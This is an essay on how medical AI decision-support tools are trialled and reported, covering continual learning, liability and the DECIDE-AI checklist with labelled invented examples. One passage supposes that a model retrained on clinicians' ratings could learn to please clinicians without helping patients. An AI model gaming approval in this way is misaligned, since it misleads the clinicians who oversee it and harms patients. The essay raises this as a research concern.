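In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose "dynamic deployment", in which the AI keeps learning from new data, patients' outcomes and users' feedback while researchers continuously monitor the results. Under this approach, researchers test the whole system, including its users, screens and update procedure.

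They mainly argue that freezing a model does not freeze the system around it, because clinicians change how they use the model and a language model's behaviour depends on what people type. They also expect hospitals to run many interacting models, which would make it impractical to test each one in isolation. Fosset and colleagues similarly argue that conventional trials are too slow and static for algorithms that evolve.

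Rosenthal and colleagues cite the precedent of early drug trials that use each patient's result to decide how to treat the next. The comparison is only partly convincing, because researchers in those trials change who gets which treatment or dose, but not the drug itself. The precedent supports changes under rules agreed in advance more than it supports an AI that can turn into something new.

The feedback can also mislead. Penda's clinicians rated only 12.5% of AI Consult's responses in 2025, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive, but patients reported no clear benefit. A model that learned from such ratings might become better at pleasing clinicians without helping patients. Retraining on patients' outcomes can mislead too, because successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too risky for surgical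 robots and for autonomous systems with no human involved.

Vasey and colleagues favour a compromise in which researchers improve the tool during small early studies, which don't aim to prove effectiveness, and then test a fixed version in a large trial. Penda did roughly this in 2025, when it made its main adjustments in the first month and based its headline results on the weeks that followed. Researchers should still be able to make urgent safety repairs to a fixed version, such as restoring alerts that fail to display, and should record the date of each repair so that they can compare results before and after it.

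If a large trial does allow other updates, the protocol should say what may change, who approves it and how the team will test each version silently before clinicians see it. Researchers also need to record which version each patient's clinician used. The law may limit how quickly sponsors can make changes. In the EU, sponsors must report changes that could substantially affect participants' safety or the reliability of the data, and usually wait at least 38 days before making them. For US studies with FDA approval, a sponsor can make some minor changes to the device and notify the agency within five working days.

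### Responsibility for a harmful decision

In the Penda trial, clinicians "retained full responsibility for patient management decisions". In practice, responsibility depends on what went wrong. Suppose a clinician prescribes a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and she sees no warning from the AI tool. If she knew the patient was pregnant and any competent colleague would have spotted the danger, the missing warning is a poor excuse. If a software fault that the clinic knew about kept the warning from appearing, much of the blame belongs to the clinic. The developer may be responsible if the model was defective, and the researchers may be responsible if they continued the study despite evidence of danger.

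Many legal systems require a patient to show that someone was at fault. Zhang (2026) explains in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* that Chinese courts ask whether the doctor took the care expected of a reasonable doctor in the same position, and judge separately whether the patient got enough information. In one case, a hospital performed an eye operation properly but was still at fault because it had not warned the patient of the complication that occurred. That case did not involve AI, but by the same logic, a hospital that hides an AI's role might be liable even if the treatment was sound. Zhang proposes that the duty to inform and the share of liability should both depend on how much of the decision the AI makes.

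Under FDA rules, a consent form cannot waive participants' right to sue for negligence. EU rules require device studies to have insurance or another way to compensate people harmed by taking part. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim from its maker without proving negligence. But the directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it may not help someone harmed by a prototype.

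A clinician's formal authority is weak evidence that she could have prevented the harm. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, note that having a professional at the end of a process does not show that her review was informed, timely or independent. They examined 28 reports and found none that tested how accountability or compensation works after an AI error. A study's records may also be one-sided. A log of dismissed alerts makes it easy to blame a clinician who ignored good advice, but she may already have seen hundreds of poor alerts, and the log won't show that they were poor unless someone has reviewed them too.

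## What the report of a live study must contain

Outsiders can judge a study only by its published report. If a paper gives the number of alerts that clinicians dismissed but not how many of those alerts were wrong, readers can't tell whether the clinicians were careless or sensible. DECIDE-AI lists the details that a report of an early live study should include so that readers can make such judgements.

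### How experts chose the items

Vasey and colleagues began with 54 candidate items, taken mainly from published studies and existing guidance. In a first survey, 123 experts answered open questions about what early live studies should report, rated each candidate's importance from 1 to 9, and proposed 64 additions. The team revised the list and sent it out again with the first ratings. This time 138 experts replied, 110 of whom had also answered the first survey.

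The ratings eliminated few candidates, since 52 of the 54 had a median score of 7 or more, which meant "important and critical". The panel of 16 made the harder choices. It met online over three days in June 2021 and voted anonymously. With the 80% threshold, any four members could keep an item out if everyone voted. The panel included Melissa McCradden, who now leads the CANAIRI project on silent trials, and Bilal Mateen, later a senior author of the AI Consult trial. Another 16 experts then checked whether the wording was clear and practical.

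The finished checklist has 17 items specific to AI, which divide into 28 parts, and ten generic items, such as objectives, statistical methods and conflicts of interest. Some experts objected that this was too much for one paper. The panel replied that authors can put details in a supplement or cite an earlier publication. Authors can also meet an item by explaining why they did not do what it covers.

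### The 17 AI-specific items

The items follow the order of a scientific paper, so a subject can come up more than once. Safety, for instance, appears under methods (item 6), results (item 13) and discussion (item 16). The items cover eight subjects.

All the example sentences describe an imaginary eight-week study of software that advises emergency doctors on whether to order a CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

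#### Intended use (items 1, 2 and 15)

The title should identify the study as an early clinical evaluation of AI decision support and name the problem the system addresses. The report should then describe the medical condition, the intended patients and users, current standard practice, where the system fits into care, and the effect it is meant to have, including on patients' health. It should end by discussing whether the results support the intended use.

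The report must state what the tool is meant to do and for which patients, so that readers can judge whether the study tested it on that task. The same model might be used to rule out clots in low-risk patients and to find them in high-risk patients, but good results on one task would not show that it can do the other.

- *Inadequate (invented):* "The tool helps doctors manage patients with chest pain."
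- *Adequate (invented):* "The tool advises emergency doctors whether an adult with chest pain or breathlessness needs a CT scan for a clot, which they now decide with a written score, and should reduce unnecessary scans without missing more clots."

#### Patients and users (items 3a, 3b, 8 and 9)

Authors should describe the patients and users in the study and state how they recruited both groups, whom they excluded, and how they decided how many to include. For patients, they should give the criteria "at both patient and data level", because a person can qualify for a study but have a record too incomplete for the AI to process. Item 8 covers methods that serve an ethical goal such as fairness, for example checking that the tool works equally well for women and men.

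Without these details, a hospital can't judge whether the results would hold for its own patients and staff. The results can depend as much on who uses the AI as on the patients. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, only the inexperienced doctors clearly improved with AI.

- *Inadequate (invented):* "Doctors used the tool for 400 patients."
- *Adequate (invented):* "Of 31 doctors invited, 12 took part, with 2 to 19 years' experience; of 460 eligible patients, we included 400, while 38 declined and 22 had no recorded oxygen level, which the tool needs."

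#### The AI system (items 4, 11 and 17)

Item 4 covers the system's version, the type of algorithm, the patients whose data trained it, and its earlier test results. Authors should also explain how they obtained and processed the inputs, how they handled missing or poor data, and how the output appeared to users, ideally with a picture. If they changed the system during the study, item 11 requires them to report when and why they did so, and any difference in outcomes afterwards. Item 17 covers access to the data and code.

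Without this information, readers can't tell whether the product a hospital could buy today is the one in the study. They are also unlikely to spot a fault like the change of image format that caused errors in the Toronto kidney model's output.

- *Inadequate (invented):* "The tool uses advanced AI to analyse the patient's record."
- *Adequate (invented):* "Version 2.3, a decision-tree model trained on 61,000 visits to four other hospitals, used age, pulse, oxygen level and blood results, produced no advice if any was missing, and displayed 'scan' or 'no scan' with the estimated risk."

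#### Setting, training and use (items 3c, 5 and 10)

Authors should describe the setting, the steps of care around the tool, when users consulted it, and "how the final supported decision was reached and by whom". They should also report how users got to know the system beforehand, how often they used it, whether they used it as intended, and whether it significantly changed how the clinic worked.

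The report of a live study must state how often clinicians used the tool and how they were coached to use it. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the tool failed or nobody opened it, and they may expect too much of a tool that succeeded. AI Consult clearly reduced errors only after Penda had coached its clinicians, so a clinic that installed the software without coaching might see little benefit.

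- *Inadequate (invented):* "Doctors received training and used the tool in routine care."
- *Adequate (invented):* "After a 40-minute session with six practice cases, doctors could open the advice from the scan order form and did so for 312 of the 400 patients; the treating doctor made every final decision."

#### Safety and errors (items 6, 13 and 16)

Authors should define what counts as a significant error, explain how they looked for errors and harm, and discuss what they found. An error can come from the AI's advice, from the supporting software or hardware, or from a user. Item 13 requires authors to report the rate of errors, their apparent causes, whether the team could correct them, and any significant effect on care. It also covers indirect harm, which could include delays in other patients' care.

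When a paper reports no harm but does not explain how the team looked for it, readers can't tell whether the tool was safe or nobody checked for harm.

- *Inadequate (invented):* "No adverse events occurred."
- *Adequate (invented):* "We reached 380 of the 400 patients by phone after 30 days and found two missed clots, one after the tool wrongly advised against a scan and one when a server fault, which we repaired the next day, kept the advice from loading; both patients recovered."

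#### Human factors (items 7 and 14a)

Authors should name the methods they used to study how people worked with the system, the tasks they examined and the users involved. They should also report on usability "according to recognised standards or frameworks". Usability means how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can use the system for its purpose.

The report must show how the advice appeared on the clinician's screen. Readers need this to judge whether a disappointing result came from poor advice or poor screen design, since a new model would fix only the advice.

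- *Inadequate (invented):* "Doctors found the tool easy to use."
- *Adequate (invented):* "An observer watched each of the 12 doctors for two shifts and saw five of them misread the risk figure; the doctors' average rating on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, was 61 out of 100."

#### Agreement with the advice (item 12)

Authors should report how often users agreed with the AI, when and why they didn't follow its recommendations, and when a recommendation changed their minds. Without this information, readers can't judge whether the advice influenced anyone, so they can't attribute the results to it.

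- *Inadequate (invented):* "Doctors usually agreed with the tool."
- *Adequate (invented):* "Doctors followed the advice for 262 of 312 patients (84%), in 21 cases reversing a decision they had recorded before seeing it; they rejected it for 50, most often (29 cases) because of an examination finding that was not in the record."

Even a full answer to item 12 may not give the two reliance rates, *r* and *s*, because the item does not require authors to establish whether the advice was right. In the imaginary study, the 50 rejections could all have been correct or all mistaken. The authors would have to follow up those patients to find out, and even then they might not learn whether an unscanned patient had a small clot.

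#### Learning curves (item 14b)

A learning curve plots users' performance against their experience. Performance is often hard to measure, so researchers may use a stand-in such as speed. Without a learning curve, readers can't judge whether the results describe beginners or practised users, or how much practice clinicians should have before a large trial begins.

- *Inadequate (invented):* "Doctors became more comfortable with the tool over time."
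- *Adequate (invented):* "Median time from opening the advice to a decision fell from 95 seconds over each doctor's first ten patients to 40 seconds after the twentieth, while the share of advice that doctors followed rose from 78% to 90%."

The rise in agreement could mean that doctors had learned to trust good advice or had stopped checking it. Authors who report both figures at least alert readers to this ambiguity.

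### Choices that experts disputed

#### Comparison groups

The DECIDE-AI panel made a comparison group optional because early studies are small and mainly address other questions, and because researchers can often estimate unassisted performance from existing data. Such a group can still help researchers estimate how large an effect to expect in a later trial. Most of the studies that Vasey and colleagues found in their literature search had one, usually the same clinicians working without AI.

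This reasoning is weakest on safety, because judging safety also requires a comparison. Two missed clots among 400 patients would be a good result if doctors normally miss six, but a bad one if they normally miss none. Existing data on the normal rate may come from different patients or a different season. But a comparison group of the same size wouldn't give a reliable answer either, because a difference between two missed clots and four could easily be chance. It is therefore reasonable to make the group optional, provided that researchers who omit it don't describe the tool as safer than ordinary care.

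#### Interpretability and trust

An output is interpretable if people can understand how the system reached it. Some experts wanted an item on interpretability because an explanation may help users trust the system and combine its advice with what else they know about a patient. Others argued that advice can be valuable even if nobody can explain it. The panel left the item out, mainly because there is no accepted way to measure interpretability.

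The CORA study supports the panel's caution. Its physicians could see the passages behind each answer, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. A statement that a tool "explains its advice" is therefore weak evidence that users can detect its errors. Authors still have to describe any explanation that users saw, because item 4 covers how the output appeared.

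The panel left out users' trust for the same reason, even though it considered trust important for planning training and for deciding when a trial should start collecting data. The items on agreement and learning curves partly cover trust, since they concern what users did with the advice and how this changed. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus process favours ideas that are already widely accepted, and expect later versions to revisit both subjects.

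#### Costs

The two items that scored below 7 in the first survey both concerned health economics. Their median score was 6, and many experts commented that economics was a separate kind of evaluation. The team dropped them before the second survey. Early costs can mislead, because a prototype may need engineers on hand and a finished product may not. But a hospital reading an early study may not learn how much staff time the tool took, unless the authors report it as a workflow change under item 10.

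### Which guideline fits which study

Most reporting guidelines for medical AI apply to a particular study design. DECIDE-AI applies to a stage of testing, whatever the design.

| Guideline | Year | Study it fits | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building or testing a prediction model | How well does the model predict? |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy study | How often does the AI's result match the true diagnosis? |
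| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early live study of decision support | Is the system usable, safe and useful at small scale? |
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Protocol of a randomized trial | What do the researchers plan to do? |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Results of a randomized trial | Does the system work, and is it safe? |

Two of these guidelines can apply to the same study. In Penda's 2025 study, there was reason to follow CONSORT-AI because the study was randomized, and DECIDE-AI because the team was still adjusting the tool. A silent trial of a diagnostic tool would come under STARD-AI because its main result is accuracy.

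#### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

STARD-AI is the newest of the five. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to the general checklist for accuracy studies, including items on dataset handling and bias.

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI likewise add 15 and 14 AI-specific items to SPIRIT and CONSORT, the general checklists for trials, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Both general checklists changed in 2025. *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* describes a new section on open science and more emphasis on harms, describing the intervention, and involving patients. Researchers running AI trials now have to combine these newer checklists with the AI-specific items from 2020.

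The guideline by Vasey and colleagues is still in its 2022 version. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, listed no successor in November 2026.

#### Additions for language models

Several newer checklists cover language models. In 2025, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues published TRIPOD-LLM, which extends TRIPOD+AI to these models. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) also covers foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

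None of these is specific to randomized trials. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that CONSORT-AI needs an extension for generative AI, which produces new text or images, because some of the guideline's items suit older kinds of software better. For example, one item requires authors to explain how they handled poor-quality input. It is harder to define when a patient's question in a chat window is too vague than when a scan is too blurred.

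A model's name may also not be enough to identify what a trial tested. "GPT-4" has referred to several versions that perform differently. Answers also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions that users usually don't see) and on settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. When the cases included examination findings, its leading diagnosis was right every time at a temperature of 0 but 89.4% of the time at a temperature of 1.

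DECIDE-AI handles this slightly better than CONSORT-AI, which refers to the version of "the AI algorithm". DECIDE-AI defines a system's version as including "the state of its components at a single point in time". Authors who follow that definition would report the prompt and settings too, but the checklist does not mention either, so many may not realize they should. Until the checklist is revised, a team reporting an early live study of a language model could use DECIDE-AI for the study and TRIPOD-LLM for the details of the model.

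The number of guidelines is becoming a problem. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability* (López Medina, 2026) identifies 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI and describes them as fragmented. Most were for research rather than for hospitals deciding whether to use a tool.

### How well published studies comply

Reviews suggest that authors leave out most of what is specific to AI, although the scores are less solid than they look. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scored 19 papers from 2020 to 2023. On average, they covered 84.7% of DECIDE-AI's generic items but only 30.3% of the 28 AI-specific parts. Nine parts were missing from every paper:

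- how users got to know the system
- how the team defined and found errors
- how it identified and reduced risks to patients
- human factors methods
- how much people used the system
- changes to the workflow
- errors and malfunctions
- usability
- learning curves

Many of these papers may not describe live studies. The reviewers treated a study as an early live evaluation if patients had given informed consent, but people can agree to have their eyes scanned for research without any doctor seeing the AI's answer. One of the 19 papers is titled "Comparison of different machine learning classifiers for glaucoma diagnosis based on Spectralis OCT" (OCT is a kind of eye scan). A study that only compares algorithms has no users to train or workflow to change. If none of the nine missing parts applied to these papers, their average score on the rest would be about 45%.

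The consent rule can also exclude live studies, since ethics boards sometimes waive consent. About half of the 19 papers came out before DECIDE-AI, and none of them cited it. The review is therefore good evidence that papers on glaucoma AI rarely discuss users or errors, but weak evidence about how well researchers report live studies.

*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that tested a tool in a clinical setting and compared the results with a control group or usual care. Of 5,987 search results, six qualified, and four of those were about when to take patients off a ventilator. The six studies met a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items.

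None of the six papers reported whether the AI's advice, the equipment or the users had caused errors, so readers cannot tell how often a tool wrongly suggested that a patient was ready to breathe unaided. None described a method for checking fairness, and only one described the tool's users. Most did not report whether clinicians acted on the advice. At one hospital, only a quarter of the intensive care doctors said they used the ventilator tool regularly, so a weak result there might reflect low use rather than a poor model.

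These six studies were live, but not all were early or small. Half were randomized, and one had 2,536 patients, so CONSORT-AI would suit some of them better than DECIDE-AI. Three appeared before 2020, when DECIDE-AI did not yet exist. The six studies' low scores still matter, because readers need to know about errors and users whichever guideline applies.

The two reviews' scores aren't directly comparable, because the glaucoma team counted 28 parts and Gupta and colleagues counted 17 items. Scores may also depend on who does the scoring. *AID-RT*, a proposal for documenting AI in radiotherapy, cites a test in which six researchers scored the same ten papers with two similar instruments, TRIPOD and PROBAST, and agreed no better than chance. One person extracted the data in each review, and in the respiratory review a second person checked the results.

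How strictly reviewers score reports also affects how complete the reports appear. Ko and colleagues scored 74 reports of randomized trials of generative AI against CONSORT-AI. Only 23% fully met the item on the system's version, and none of the 72 reports that should have described how the researchers handled poor or missing input did so fully. But a report fully met an item only if it satisfied every question the reviewers had written for that item. One question about the version was whether the researchers had used the same version in earlier studies, so many of the other 77% may well have named their model. An earlier review of 65 AI trials, which Ko and colleagues cite, found that the median trial met 90% of CONSORT-AI. Different scoring rules may explain part of the large gap between the two reviews' results.

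Of the 74 reports, 17 described trials that were not live because researchers used written or standardized cases instead of real patient encounters.

The nine of the 74 reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others. This does not prove that the checklist improved them, because careful authors may be more likely to use one. The nine were not clearly better at reporting the AI system's version. Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that CONSORT, the general checklist for trials, improved reporting, but the glaucoma and respiratory reviews cannot show whether DECIDE-AI has done the same.

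### Limits of the checklist

A complete report can describe a poor study. Suppose the imaginary CT study had included only two doctors, both of whom had helped design the tool, with no patient follow-up or usability testing. Its report could still meet the relevant items if it disclosed all this and gave the reasons. Readers would at least know not to rely on the results.

A DECIDE-AI score therefore measures how completely a paper reports a study, not how good the study was. The EQUATOR Network warns against using reporting guidelines to judge how well a study was designed, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* notes that completing a checklist "does not certify clinical usefulness". Gupta and colleagues nevertheless used DECIDE-AI to assess the quality of their six studies, and concluded from the low scores that methodological rigour was inconsistent. The scores show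 only that the papers omitted information, and some teams may have checked for errors without reporting it.

DECIDE-AI also assumes that a user makes the decision. Twelve of its 28 AI-specific parts refer to users, their decisions or usability. Most of these would be hard to apply to autonomous eye screening, or to the later phases of Utah's pilot, in which a prescription renewal goes to the pharmacy before any doctor sees it. An author could mark them "not applicable" and leave out what readers most need to know.

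None of the five guidelines in the table is designed for an early live study of such a system. López Medina found that only 24.4% of frameworks for clinical AI covered human oversight. A useful report on Utah's second phase would state what information the pharmacists had and how many unsafe renewals reached patients.
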